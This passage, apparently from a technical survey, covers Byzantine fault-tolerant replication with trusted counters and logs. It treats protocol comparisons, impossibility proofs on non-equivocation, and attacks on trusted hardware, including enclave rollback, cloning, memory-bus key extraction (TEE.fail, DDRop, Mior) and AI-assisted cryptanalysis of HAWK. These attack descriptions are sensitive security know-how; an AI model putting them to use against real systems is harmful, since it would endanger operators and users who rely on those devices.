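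Hybster divides requests among several partitions, each with its own trusted counter, and merges the results into one order by a fixed rule. Bessani and colleagues report that Hybster's counters, running in separate SGX enclaves, performed more than a million certification operations per second on four processor cores. Gupta and colleagues object that each partition still works in sequence, and that faulty leaders of different partitions could collude to stall the service.

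Gupta and colleagues tested a version of A2M-PBFT-EA that handles requests in parallel. It was at most 6% faster than the ordinary version, because every replica was waiting for its trusted device. Handling requests in parallel therefore helps little when each machine has a single busy device. They did not test Hybster, so their result doesn't show whether its multiple devices would solve the problem.

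### More machines or more work per machine?

In their main test, Gupta and colleagues set f = 8, so the protocols that need 3f + 1 replicas, including PBFT and the FlexiTrust pair, had 25, and those that need 2f + 1 had 17. They ran a standard database workload on 16-core cloud machines and used SGX counters without rollback protection.

PBFT outperformed every protocol with 2f + 1 replicas. Flexi-BFT had up to 22% higher throughput than PBFT and 87% higher than MinBFT. Flexi-ZZ had up to 58% higher throughput than PBFT and 77% higher than MinZZ. When Gupta and colleagues turned off parallel processing, the advantage disappeared, and Flexi-BFT had 33% less throughput than MinZZ. The gains therefore depend on parallel processing and don't come from the extra replicas alone.

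Flexi-ZZ's larger groups also handled between 21% and 42% more requests per machine than MinZZ in a comparison with f between 4 and 32. This measure leaves out the effort of making each extra replica different from the rest, which is the main reason for wanting fewer replicas.

Bessani and colleagues consider the results an artefact of the implementation, and count the operations each protocol requires. Their formulas give these approximate figures for f = 8.

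| Per decision | PBFT | Flexi-BFT | MinBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the leader handles | 48 | 24 | 16 |
| Signatures the busiest replica makes or checks | 17 | 17 | 9 |
| Trusted-device accesses in succession | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Flexi-BFT's leader sends each proposal to 3f backups instead of 2f, which takes 50% more bandwidth. This difference did not show up in the results, so Bessani and colleagues infer that the tests never saturated the network. They allow some exceptions, such as when replies are very large and a bigger group can share the work of sending them.

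The operation counts and the measurements may both be right. Gupta and colleagues explain that the machines running A2M-PBFT-EA were partly idle because they were waiting for messages, and halving a machine's work does not speed it up while it waits. Researchers still disagree about whether a well-built protocol with 2f + 1 replicas can keep its machines busy. Gupta and colleagues measured protocols that mostly could not, while Bessani and colleagues argued from design and from separate measurements of Hybster. Testing Hybster and Flexi-BFT on the same software and machines would be much more informative than either group's evidence.

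### Which counter is the leader using?

Bessani and colleagues also question whether the FlexiTrust protocols are safe as published. A new leader may create a new counter, and the description doesn't explain how all correct replicas agree on which counter is current. A faulty leader could create counter q, bind one request to number 12, and send it to Bob's replica. It could then create counter q′, bind a different request to number 12, and send that to Carol's. Both certificates would be genuine, because the leader's one device can hold both counters.

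Gupta and colleagues require the leader to share a certificate proving that a counter is new. The certificate alone does not solve the problem, because both counters are new and the leader is the only source of information about them. Hybster avoids this problem by putting the view number, which all the replicas concerned already know, in every identifier.

Another doubt concerns how Flexi-BFT changes leaders. Gupta and colleagues describe the procedure as identical to PBFT's, but PBFT's was designed for three phases and Flexi-BFT has two. Bessani and colleagues don't claim to have proved either protocol unsafe, because the published descriptions are too incomplete for that. Their criticism shows that a protocol can use a sound counter and still leave room for equivocation, but a fuller specification might resolve their doubts.

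### Trusted logs in Tendermint

Many blockchains already punish equivocation, so the case for trusted counters is different there. *SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026) surveys research on Tendermint, a consensus protocol that secures many blockchains. Tendermint's participants, called validators, put up money as a stake, and their voting power is proportional to it. The protocol is safe as long as faulty validators hold less than a third of the voting power. A validator that signs two conflicting votes in the same round leaves proof of this and can lose part of its stake.

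One design in the survey gives every validator an A2M with a log slot for each protocol step, so no validator can obtain attestations for two conflicting votes in the same step. The protocol can then tolerate faults in fewer than half of the validators, up from fewer than a third. It is the only design that the survey classifies as strengthening Tendermint's safety.

Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi's design needs digital signatures for transferable authentication, and it assumes a reliable way to broadcast messages and a trustworthy A2M at every validator. The limit of one-half is on the number of validators, not their stake, so it applies to voting power only if every validator has the same amount. The paper proves the result mathematically but does not measure speed.

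They class the benefit as prevention rather than attribution. The A2M design prevents equivocation as long as its trusted components work correctly, whereas ordinary Tendermint can identify and punish equivocators after a fork.

Tendermint can also fork without any validator equivocating within a round. A validator committed to one block may support another in a later round without the evidence that the rules require. The survey calls this amnesia and notes that signed votes alone do not prove it. Separate log slots would not prevent it by themselves, because the two votes belong to different steps. The protocol must also enforce its rules about when a validator may change its vote.

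## What has been proved about the power of non-equivocation?

Protocols such as MinBFT need only 2f + 1 replicas because every replica has a trusted counter or log. Clement and colleagues asked how much of that reduction comes from non-equivocation itself. They proved that when messages can take arbitrarily long, neither non-equivocation nor signatures alone reduces the number of replicas needed. With both, a group can tolerate Byzantine faults with no more replicas than it would need to tolerate crashes.

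### Reliable broadcast

Clement and colleagues proved these limits for reliable broadcast, a modest task in which one machine, the sender, sends a message to all the others. A machine "delivers" a message when it accepts that message as final. A reliable broadcast protocol must meet five conditions.

- Sender termination. A correct sender delivers its own message.
- Completeness. If one correct machine delivers a message, every correct machine eventually delivers one.
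- Validity. If the sender is correct, correct machines deliver only what it sent.
- Agreement. No two correct machines deliver different messages.
- Integrity. A correct machine delivers at most one message.

If the sender is faulty, the machines may deliver nothing. Clement and colleagues chose reliable broadcast because consensus and replication are harder, so a group too small for reliable broadcast is also too small for the other two.

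Reliable broadcast is easy if machines can only crash. When a machine first receives a message, it forwards the message to all the others and then delivers it. If the sender crashes after reaching only one correct machine, the other correct machines still receive the message. This tolerates f crashes with f + 1 machines, whereas tolerating f Byzantine faults without special equipment takes 3f + 1.

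### Lying without equivocating

The simple protocol fails if a machine misreports the message it is relaying. Suppose A is the sender and sends "pay Alice" to B and C, but its message to C is slow. B is faulty and reports to everyone that A sent "pay Bob". Everyone gets the same report from B, so a device that prevents equivocation does not block it.

Clement and colleagues divide n = 3f machines into three groups of f, called A, B and C, and put the sender in A. They assume that some protocol solves reliable broadcast without transferable authentication, and compare four runs of it to prove that C cannot always protect itself by waiting for A.

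1. C has crashed, and the sender broadcasts "pay Bob". A and B cannot wait for C for ever, so they deliver "pay Bob" by some time t.
2. C is correct, but its messages are slow. Until time t, A and B see what they saw in run 1, so they deliver "pay Bob". Then A crashes, and C never hears from it. Because B is correct and has delivered "pay Bob", C must eventually deliver it too, with only B's word to go on.
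3. Nobody is faulty, but messages between A and C are even slower than before. C sees what it saw in run 2, so it delivers "pay Bob" before it hears from A.
4. B is faulty, and the sender broadcasts "pay Alice". B sends exactly the messages it sent in run 3, as though the sender had said "pay Bob". Messages between A and C are slow again, so C sees what it saw in run 3 and delivers "pay Bob". The sender is correct, so it must deliver its own message, "pay Alice".

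In run 4, two correct machines deliver different messages, so the supposed protocol does not work. B never contradicted itself, because it sent everyone the same messages, copied from another possible run. Transferable authentication would have stopped B, because B would have had to show C a copy of "pay Bob" signed by the sender.

*Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine* distinguishes equivocation faults, in which a machine makes conflicting statements, from evasion faults, in which a machine sends a message that a correct machine could not have sent after receiving the same messages. B's lie is an evasion fault. The paper finds that equivocation is easier to detect than evasion when message delays have no known limit. Two conflicting signed statements are enough to prove equivocation, whereas exposing B requires evidence of what B received.

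The impossibility depends on the rule that a correct sender must deliver its own message. Decentralized Thoughts' *Neither non-equivocation nor transferability alone is enough for tolerating minority corruptions* (2021) gives a three-machine version of the proof and points out that the sender in run 4 could wait to hear from C and then deliver "pay Bob" as well. That would violate validity but preserve agreement. The post therefore suggests that non-equivocation alone might be enough for some weaker task with 2f + 1 machines.

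The result applies to a simpler device than A2M or TrInc. Decentralized Thoughts describes it as a trusted module that every outgoing message must pass through and that blocks any second version of a message. With this device, B would know what A said because the message arrived over A's connection, but B could not prove it to C. The result does not undermine A2M or TrInc, because their attestations are transferable.

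### Signatures without non-equivocation

Signatures alone are not enough either. The proof is like the earlier argument about slow links, except that the sender's group, A, is now faulty. A sends C a signed "pay Alice" and B a signed "pay Bob", while messages between B and C are slow. B and C cannot wait for each other, so they deliver different messages.

If messages always arrive within a known time, signatures are enough, because B and C can compare what they received before delivering anything. Lamport and colleagues' solution with signed orders works this way. *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (Roughgarden, 2021) cites a proof by Dolev and Strong that this takes at least f + 1 rounds of messages.

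### Turning a crash-tolerant protocol into a Byzantine-tolerant one

Combining the two properties fixes the simple broadcast protocol. The sender binds "pay Alice" to a context identifier, and every recipient forwards the attested message before delivering it. B cannot forge an attested "pay Bob", and a faulty sender cannot get a second message accepted for the same identifier.

Clement and colleagues extended this to any protocol that tolerates crashes. They left the protocol's program unchanged and added a layer around it that checks messages. A machine signs and sends each message m together with a sequence number k and all the messages it has received and sent.

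1. It checks the sender's signature, and checks that k matches the length of the history.
2. It checks the signature on every message in that history.
3. It starts a fresh copy of the sender's program, feeds it the messages that the sender received, and confirms that the program produces the messages that the sender sent.
4. It repeats these checks for each message that the sender received, using the history enclosed with that message, and so on back to the beginning.

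The recipient passes m to its own program only if all the checks succeed. For example, if B announces that a majority has voted for request 12, C reruns B's program on the votes B claims to have received. Each vote must have its author's signature and a history that justifies it, so B can no longer attribute "pay Bob" to a sender who never sent it.

Signatures and replay still leave a faulty machine one way to escape detection. B could keep two histories, one in which Alice's request arrived first and one in which Bob's did. Each would pass replay, because a correct machine could have produced either. Non-equivocation prevents this by allowing only one valid message for each sequence number. Two correct recipients may know histories of different lengths, but the shorter one is always the beginning of the longer one.

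A faulty machine can still stop, send nothing to some of the others, or act as if it never received a message. On a slow network, other machines cannot distinguish these faults from crashes and delays, which the original protocol already tolerates. Madsen's doctoral thesis (2023) describes a related translation that uses trusted hardware to reduce Byzantine faults to omissions.

Like PeerReview's replay, the translation requires a deterministic program and cannot reveal that an input from outside the group was false.

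The translation adds no machines or messages, but it makes each message much longer. If two machines take turns and each message includes full copies of all the earlier ones, the first message contains one payload, the second two, the third four, and the twentieth more than half a million. Clement and colleagues acknowledged that the method was clearly impractical, and suggested that machines could reuse earlier checks and agree on checkpoints. Engineers have since looked for more efficient translations. *Recipe* (2025) and Giantsidi and colleagues' work on TNIC both treat the two properties as the requirements for converting crash-tolerant protocols, and use modern hardware to provide them.

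The fourth step needs more care when a protocol, rather than a device, provides non-equivocation. *The Impact of RDMA on Agreement* (2019) considers two faulty machines, q₁ and q₂. Machine q₁ gives two different messages the same number and signs both, and q₂ claims in its history to have delivered one of them. The signature is genuine even if the correct machines delivered the other message. A recipient therefore has to check both who signed the enclosed message and that it is the one the group accepted. With a trusted counter, checking the attestation is enough to establish both.

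### Can two correct machines miss each other?

*The Impact of RDMA on Agreement* obtains non-equivocation from shared memory, in which each machine has an area that only it can write to and all the others can read. This approach needs 2f + 1 machines, as a trusted counter does, but shared memory also provides a guarantee that a counter cannot.

Ben-David and Nayak identified the difference in *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication*. Both kinds of hardware prevent equivocation, so they looked at whether correct machines are guaranteed to receive each other's messages. A system provides unidirectional communication if it can run in rounds such that, whenever two correct machines both send a message in a round, at least one of them receives the other's message before starting its own next round.

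Shared memory provides this if every machine writes its message before reading the other machines' areas. If p writes before q does, p's message is already there when q reads, because q reads only after it has written.

Trusted logs and counters do not provide unidirectional communication. To cover all such devices at once, Ben-David and Nayak used a stronger tool, sequenced reliable broadcast, in which the sender numbers its messages and every correct machine delivers them in order, without gaps. They showed that sequenced reliable broadcast can do everything a trinket can, and a trinket can do everything an A2M can. So if sequenced reliable broadcast cannot provide unidirectional communication, neither can the devices.

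The proof compares three scenarios. When there are five machines, two of which may be faulty, the groups are machine p, machine q, and a set Q of the other three.

1. p has crashed, and q's messages to Q are slow. The members of Q hear from neither p nor q, but they have to start the next round, because both might have failed. q hears from Q but not from p, and it also has to move on.
2. q has crashed, and p's messages to Q are slow. By the same reasoning, p starts the next round without hearing from q.
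3. Nobody has crashed, but all messages from p and q to other machines are slow. p sees what it saw in scenario 2, and q sees what it saw in scenario 1. Both start the next round, and neither has heard the other.

For larger groups, Q has n − f members and q stands for a set of f − 1 machines. No machine sends a false message in any of these scenarios, so preventing false messages does not help. A trusted counter restricts the messages p can send but does not control when they reach q.

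The proof requires f to be greater than 1. Ben-David and Nayak showed that if only one machine can fail and there are at least three machines, reliable broadcast does provide unidirectional communication. Each machine can then safely wait for messages from all but one of the group, so any third machine must have heard from p or q and can forward what it heard.

Unidirectional communication can in turn prevent equivocation with 2f + 1 machines and signatures. If a faulty sender gives "pay Alice" to p and "pay Bob" to q, and both p and q are correct, they will not both accept the messages they received.

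1. Each machine signs the message it received and sends it to all the others in a unidirectional round. By the end of the round, at least one of p and q has seen the conflicting message, and it refuses to go further.
2. A machine that has collected f + 1 matching copies and seen no conflict signs the collection as a first-level proof. Two correct machines can therefore never sign first-level proofs for different messages.
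3. A machine that has collected f + 1 matching first-level proofs combines them into a second-level proof and delivers the message. At least one of the f + 1 proofs comes from a correct machine, so second-level proofs for two different messages cannot both exist.

Shared memory is therefore strictly more powerful than a trusted log or counter when more than one machine can fail. However, the memory has to stay reachable and enforce its write permissions, whereas a trusted counter operates entirely within its own machine. Timely delivery is more powerful than either, since both machines would receive each other's messages in every round.

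### Which machines' values count?

The reduction from 3f + 1 machines to 2f + 1 also depends on the kind of agreement required. Strong agreement requires the machines to settle on a value that some correct machine started with, while weak agreement also allows a value that only a faulty machine proposed. Non-equivocation and signatures make weak agreement possible with 2f + 1 machines, but strong agreement still takes 3f + 1 unless messages arrive within a known time. Ben-David and Nayak take this limit from earlier work.

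A short argument with three machines, one of which may be faulty, shows why. Each machine starts with 0 or 1.

1. A is faulty but follows the program, using the value 1. B and C are correct and start with 0, but C's messages are slow. B cannot wait for C, which may have crashed, and the only permitted answer is 0.
2. B is faulty but follows the program, using the value 0. A and C are correct and start with 1, but C's messages are slow. A has to settle on 1.
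3. C has crashed. A is correct and starts with 1, and B is correct and starts with 0. A sees what it saw in situation 2 and settles on 1, while B sees what it saw in situation 1 and settles on 0.

The same argument works for three groups of f machines. The faulty machine sends every other machine the same signed messages, and replaying its program reveals nothing wrong, because only its starting value is in doubt. A doesn't need to lie in situation 1, since it could really have started with 1 and then crashed after B decided. The limit therefore also applies to systems in which machines only crash.

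If messages arrive within a known time, B can wait for C's value. In a group of 2f + 1 machines, each one then hears from at least f + 1 correct machines, enough to outvote the faulty ones. The table compares the settings when f is greater than 1 and machines can sign messages.

| Setting | Does at least one of two correct machines hear the other in each round? | Machines needed for weak agreement | Machines needed for strong agreement |
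|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited delays, signatures only | No | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Unlimited delays, trusted logs or counters | No | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Shared memory with write permissions | Yes | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Delivery within a known time | Yes, both do | 2f + 1 or fewer | 2f + 1 |

A replicated service normally needs only weak agreement. Clients sign their requests, so even a faulty leader can propose only genuine ones, and any of those can run next. Strong agreement matters when the machines have to agree on their own values, for example when several sensors must settle on a reading that at least one working sensor reported.

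### Groups in which only some machines have the device

The results so far assume that every machine has the trusted device. In practice, operators install new hardware gradually, and may stop trusting some of it after someone finds a vulnerability. Gunn and colleagues therefore asked how many machines in a group need the device before the group can tolerate more faults.

Let m be the number of machines with the device. When messages can be delayed, a protocol that is both safe and live can tolerate f faults only if

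n ≥ 3f + 1 or m ≥ 2f + 1.

The proof uses an earlier result that any two quorums must share a machine that cannot fail in a fully Byzantine way. If neither condition holds, two quorums can overlap in as few as n − 2f machines, which is at most f, so all of them could be faulty. At most 2f machines have the device, so at least n − 2f do not. The overlap could therefore consist entirely of faulty machines without the device, which contradicts the earlier result.

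Devices thus add no fault tolerance until more than two-thirds of the group have them. A group of 100 machines tolerates 33 faults with anywhere from 0 to 68 devices. The 69th device raises the limit to 34, and every two devices after that raise it by one, up to 49.

A smaller number of devices can still make a protocol faster. In SACZyzzyva, Gunn and colleagues' protocol, only f + 1 of the 3f + 1 replicas need a counter, and only the current leader uses one. SACZyzzyva and Flexi-ZZ need only 2f + 1 replies to finish quickly, whereas Zyzzyva and MinZZ need a reply from every replica. An earlier variant of Zyzzyva also coped with slow replicas, but it needed 5f + 1 replicas in total.

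The main contribution of *Breaking Fault Lines* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2027) is Raftel, a protocol designed to reach the same limit on faults for groups with any mixture of machines. The paper appeared in September 2026, ahead of a conference in April 2027. It also derives the limit and calls it previously overlooked, although Gunn and colleagues had proved in 2019 that no protocol could do better.

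Raftel accepts two kinds of quorum. A mixed quorum has n − f votes from any machines. A trusted quorum has votes only from machines with the device, and the number it needs is the larger of f + 1 and a majority of those machines. In a group of ten that tolerates three faults and has four devices, a decision takes seven votes from any machines or all four votes from those with devices. If one of the four does not respond, the group needs seven votes.

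Raftel is safe only if any two quorums share a machine that cannot vote both ways. Wen and colleagues check each combination.

- Two trusted quorums each contain a majority of the machines with devices, so they share at least one such machine.
- A mixed quorum leaves out only f machines, so it must include at least one of the f + 1 or more in a trusted quorum.
- Two mixed quorums share at least n − 2f machines. If n ≥ 3f + 1, at least one of these is correct. Otherwise m ≥ 2f + 1, so fewer than n − 2f machines lack the device, and the overlap must include one that has it.

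When the leader has a device, the protocol also skips two of the phases that guard against conflicting proposals. Wen and colleagues tested Raftel with 97 replicas, 33 of them with devices, and simulated network round trips of 100 milliseconds. When only replicas with devices served as leaders, Raftel had about twice the throughput of HotStuff, a protocol without trusted hardware, and 61% lower latency. With no devices, it performed about as well as HotStuff. In a separate test on a fast local network, skipping the phases helped slightly more than the smaller quorum.

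A pipelined version of Raftel had 19% lower throughput than Achilles, a protocol in which all 2f + 1 replicas have devices. Wen and colleagues attribute the gap to Raftel's leader having to send each proposal to a larger group, of 3f + 1 replicas.

These measurements support the claim that a few devices can speed up a group. They do not test the other benefit, tolerating more faults, because the main experiments used 3f + 1 replicas, which can tolerate f faults without any devices. The fault tests covered only crashed leaders. The safety proof assumes that nobody can extract a device's keys or return it to an earlier state.

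## What happens when the trusted device is rolled back or broken?

Wen and colleagues assume, as others do, that nobody can extract a device's keys or return it to an earlier state. *Fides* (2025), a protocol for replicas with SGX, also leaves most attacks on the device out of its threat model, on the grounds that processor updates, hardened cryptographic libraries and mechanisms that preserve saved state can deal with them. But a trusted counter or log prevents equivocation only as long as the counter never decreases, the key never leaves the device, no two devices share an identity, and the cryptography remains unbroken.

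A single device failure can split a group. Suppose seven replicas run MinBFT, so that two quorums of four may share only the leader. A leader whose device is broken can propose "pay Alice" to three replicas and "pay Bob" to the other three while messages between the two sets are slow. Each set has four votes, counting the leader's, so the two sets execute different requests. The group can tolerate three faulty replicas if their devices are sound, but not even one whose device is broken. PBFT with seven replicas would tolerate two that equivocate freely.

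### Replaying an old copy

An SGX enclave loses its working memory when it stops. To survive a restart, it encrypts its state with a key that only protected code can use, and the host stores the result on disk. The host cannot read or alter the saved state, but it can keep old copies. *CHIMERA* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this lets the host make a replica vote twice. With a trusted counter, the attack would work as follows.

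1. The counter stands at 46, and the enclave saves its state.
2. The enclave binds "pay Alice" to 47 and saves its state again.
3. The host stops the enclave and restarts it with the older copy.
4. The enclave reads that its counter stands at 46, and binds "pay Bob" to 47.

Both attestations are genuine, and the enclave has followed its program throughout. Van Dijk, Rhodes and colleagues explain in *Offline Untrusted Storage with Immediate Detection of Forking and Replay Attacks* that encryption keeps stored data private and signatures show who wrote it, but neither shows that the data is the latest version.

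The usual remedy is to stamp each saved copy with the value of a separate counter that the host cannot turn back. After a restart, the program compares the stamp with the counter. If the counter has reached 47, a copy stamped 46 fails the check.

One hardware counter can protect many programs or files. In van Dijk and colleagues' design, each file has a virtual counter, whose value is the hardware counter's reading when that file last changed. To prove that a value is current, the host provides the hardware's signed record of every later increment, which shows that none was for that file.

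### A power failure at the wrong moment

TrInc keeps its counter inside the trusted device, called a trinket, so the host has no saved copy to replay. But the host stores the attestations, and a power failure can lose one. Suppose Charlie's trinket binds a message to counter value 47, and his computer loses power before it writes the attestation to disk. Charlie can no longer show which message was bound to 47. Alice may suspect that he has shown the message to Bob and is hiding it from her, and she may stop trusting him.

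After the restart, Charlie recovers the missing attestation from the trinket's queue of recent attestations. Levin and colleagues suggest a queue of perhaps ten entries. A single entry would be enough for safety, but the host would then have to write each attestation to disk before requesting the next.

The trinket puts an attestation in the queue just before it raises the counter, so an owner might try to cut the power between those two steps. The queue would then contain an attestation for 47 while the counter was still at 46, and the owner could obtain a second attestation for 47. To prevent this, the trinket checks the queue whenever it starts up and deletes any attestation numbered above the counter's value.

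An enclave that relies on a separate counter has a harder problem, because it cannot raise the counter and save its state in one step. If it raises the counter first and then crashes, its newest saved copy no longer matches the counter, and it cannot tell whether it crashed or the host is replaying an old copy. If it saves first and then crashes, the counter still matches the previous copy, so the host can replay that copy.

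The counter's delay, which slowed MinBFT on a TPM, is also a problem for state that changes with every request.

### Recovery with help from other replicas

A replica in a group can recover some of its state from the others. Liu and colleagues sort existing defences against rollback into four categories.

- Counters. The replica protects every change to its saved state with a trusted counter. It can recover its exact state, but normal operation is slow.
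- Other replicas' memory. The replica fetches the log of requests from the others. They cannot reliably tell it how it voted, so it has to sit out any round in which it may already have voted.
- Larger groups or quorums. The protocol accepts that some replicas may have gone back in time, and makes quorums overlap by more. In the group of seven, requiring five votes instead of four would make any two quorums share at least three replicas, so the votes would stay consistent with two broken devices. However, three silent replicas could then stall the group.
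- Rejoining as a new member. The replica abandons its old state and copies everything from the others. For a large blockchain, this can take hours or days.

*Scalable Byzantine Consensus via Hardware-assisted Secret Sharing*, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2016), describes FastBFT, a protocol in which a trusted device resets its counter to a value only after receiving at least f + 1 consistent signed reports of that value from replicas. At least one report must come from a correct replica, so the faulty ones cannot choose a false value by themselves. FastBFT still assumes that each device has some memory that resists rollback.

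Chimera combines the first two methods. It runs a crash-tolerant protocol, such as Raft, entirely inside protected virtual machines on 2f + 1 computers. It divides time into epochs, which correspond to PBFT's views, and each replica may vote for only one leader per epoch. Chimera recovers a replica's log from copies on other machines. But only the replica itself has a reliable record of its epoch and vote, so Chimera protects that record with a trusted counter.

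The counter rises by exactly one each time the replica enters a new epoch, so its value always equals the epoch number. The replica raises the counter, saves its epoch and vote, and only then sends the vote. Suppose it votes for B in epoch 8, and the host restarts it with its saved state from epoch 7. The counter reads 8, so the replica moves to epoch 8 but does not vote in it. It does the same after an ordinary crash between raising the counter and saving. The replica therefore doesn't need to distinguish a crash from an attack, and it gives up its vote in only one epoch.

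This works because a replica can vote only as it enters an epoch. If it could enter epoch 8, save its state and vote later, two different saved copies would carry the number 8, and the host could choose between them.

A second counter records whether the replica was a leader when it stopped. A restarted leader begins a new epoch, collects replies from f + 1 replicas and adopts the most up-to-date log among them. Any committed request is on f + 1 of the 2f + 1 replicas, so at least one reply comes from a replica that has it.

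Liu and colleagues tested recovery with 21 replicas on a fast local network. They stopped ten replicas, each with 5 gigabytes of log entries, and restarted them while clients kept sending requests. The table shows how long a replica took to rejoin.

| Method | Recovery time |
|---|---|
| No protection against rollback | 6.15 seconds |
| Counter for every change | 6.32 seconds |
| Chimera | 6.43 seconds |
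| Other replicas' memory | 24.53 seconds, plus a wait of two epochs |
| Rejoining as a new member | 117.02 seconds |

Chimera's figure depends on an optimisation that lets a replica rejoin before it has the leader's latest entries. Without it, recovery took about 18 seconds.

In normal operation, Chimera was faster than even the unprotected version, by about 10% on average with simulated long-distance delays and by 68% in a group of three on the local network. The gain comes from writing the log to disk in the background, which Chimera can do because other replicas can supply missing entries. The most recent entries may therefore exist only in memory, so a power cut that hit most of the group at once could presumably lose some of them.

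Liu and colleagues also checked a formal model of the recovery procedure and found no counterexample within the limits of the search. Their implementation used a software counter instead of a hardware one, and each update to it needs a round of communication. Chimera's guarantees therefore depend on that counter never decreasing.

### Two copies with one identity

With TrInc, the manufacturer is responsible for giving each trinket a different identity. Enclaves are easier to duplicate because a host may be able to start the same program twice from the same saved state. Both copies can pass a check against a hardware counter at start-up, since that state is the latest. One copy can then bind "pay Alice" to counter value 47 while the other binds "pay Bob" to the same value.

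Liu and colleagues leave this attack, called cloning, outside Chimera's scope, but note that a TPM can help prevent it. Drawing every number from one hardware counter would also prevent it, but each attestation would then have to wait for that counter.

### Taking the key out of the chip

A stolen key does more damage than a rollback because the thief no longer needs the device. The damage is greatest when a group shares one secret key for speed, as trinkets and TNIC cards can, because anyone who extracts the key from one device can forge attestations from any member.

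*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed that people with physical access to a server could extract such secrets from current Intel and AMD systems. The researchers observed traffic between the processor and its memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had passed as fully up to date, and used them to sign false reports about unprotected software. On AMD machines, they recovered signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. A trusted counter running in such a virtual machine would depend on the same kind of key.

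AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for its technology. Intel (2025) also said that such attacks remain out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that a software update cannot change how current processors encrypt memory. Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against.

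The exclusion of physical attacks matters little if the suspect is a remote intruder, but customers could lose the whole guarantee if it is the owner, who can open the servers. Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use these chips specifically to avoid trusting the operator, even though the chips' makers rely on the operator for physical security. They showed that a malicious operator in BuilderNet, a service in the Ethereum ecosystem, could extract secrets and profit from advance knowledge of other people's transactions without detection.

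Enclaves in server processors should not count as tamper-resistant hardware in Chun and colleagues' sense, because the processor makers do not promise resistance to a malicious owner with physical access.

### Attacks and fixes in 2026

TEE.fail only reads memory traffic, but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents a device, built from $159 of parts, that discards some of the processor's writes to memory. The old data stays in place, and the processor accepts it as current because the memory encryption on these servers doesn't check that data is the latest version. An attacker needs brief access to the machine to install the device, and can then work entirely through software.

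DDRop in effect rolls back memory while the machine is running. Hybster avoids ordinary rollback by never restoring its counter from disk, but that precaution would not help if an attacker could discard an in-memory update to the counter. The published demonstrations attacked protected virtual machines, not trusted counters. On Intel's system, the demonstrations included forging the report that a remote customer uses to check which software is running.

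Two attacks on AMD servers, made public in November 2026, work without tapping the memory connection. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious host can read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, or obtain valid attestation reports for the wrong software. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can recover protected data from inside the processor. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), Mior's memory attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on the one processor tested, and the Skyfall team recovered a disk-encryption key. Mior requires control of the hypervisor, the start-up firmware and an attached device such as a graphics card, all of which a server's owner has.

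AMD is fixing both flaws, because its protection is supposed to withstand a malicious host. The Hacker News reports that AMD has listed fixes dated August 12, and planned to give server makers the firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Customers then have to get the update from their server's maker. The server's owner has to install it, even if the owner is the suspected attacker.

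### Forged signatures

Evidence of equivocation also depends on cryptography. Alice and Carol's two signed heads prove that a server forked its log only if nobody else can produce the server's signature. If Carol could forge it, she could invent the second head and accuse an honest server. A dishonest server could dismiss a genuine pair by claiming that one head was forged. Forgery could also lead PeerReview to permanently expose a correct node, which its proofs rule out only if signatures are sound.

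Old evidence would also lose its value unless someone had preserved it in a way that did not depend on the broken algorithm. For example, a witness could store dated copies of signed heads and re-sign them with a newer algorithm before anyone could forge the old signatures.

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5, 2026 that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The statement names no algorithms and withholds the methods, so it does not show that any particular signature scheme or trusted device is unsafe. The companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier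 than they had intended.

A weak signature scheme would have much the same effect on a trusted device as a stolen key, but an attacker would not need physical access. Someone who could forge the manufacturer's signature could also certify devices that do not exist. Using shared secret keys instead may not solve the problem, because TrInc encrypts the shared key with each trinket's public key to deliver it. If that encryption were broken, anyone who had recorded the delivery could recover the shared key. Replacing the algorithm may require replacing the device, since the manufacturer provides a trinket's key pair and certificate.

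A weak hash function could let a sender equivocate even if the counter and signature were sound. A trinket binds a number to the hash of a message, so a sender who found two messages with the same hash could send one to Alice and the other to Bob with the same attestation.

Newer algorithms can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes a full attack on a weaker version of HAWK. The attack takes a few hours, recovers keys and signs messages of the attacker's choice. No production systems were affected, but forgeries like these would undermine a proof of equivocation.

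### Devices from several makers, and witnesses as well

One partial remedy is to require attestations from more than one manufacturer's hardware. *Proof of Trusted Execution* (2025) proposes a blockchain design in which devices from different manufacturers run the same program and a result counts only if several agree. A flaw in one manufacturer's chip is then not enough to forge a result.

If each replica has one device and different replicas use different makers, a flaw in one maker's chips can still let a faulty replica vote twice, which may be enough to split a group with small quorums. Requiring attestations from two makers for every vote avoids this, but a replica then cannot vote if either device fails. Devices from different makers may also share weaknesses. TEE.fail and DDRop both affect Intel and AMD servers, and an owner who holds both devices can attack both.

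Chuang and colleagues describe another response, in which users check that a processor is in a secure data centre or accept only specific processors known to be in safe places. This helps against strangers who join a network with hardware at home, but not for customers who distrust the data centre's operator.

Witnesses can provide a further check by keeping copies of a device's attestations. Suppose a witness has seen attestations up to number 60, and the owner then rolls the device back to 46. If the witness sends a nonce and the device returns a status report showing 46, the witness knows that the counter has fallen. The owner could hide the drop by using up numbers until the counter passed 60 again, but there would then be two sets of attestations for 47 to 60, and the witness would already have the first.

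If the device signs with its own private key, two attestations that bind different messages to counter value 47 would prove to anyone that the device had failed or its key had leaked. With a secret key shared by the group, the conflict would show that something was wrong but not which member was responsible.

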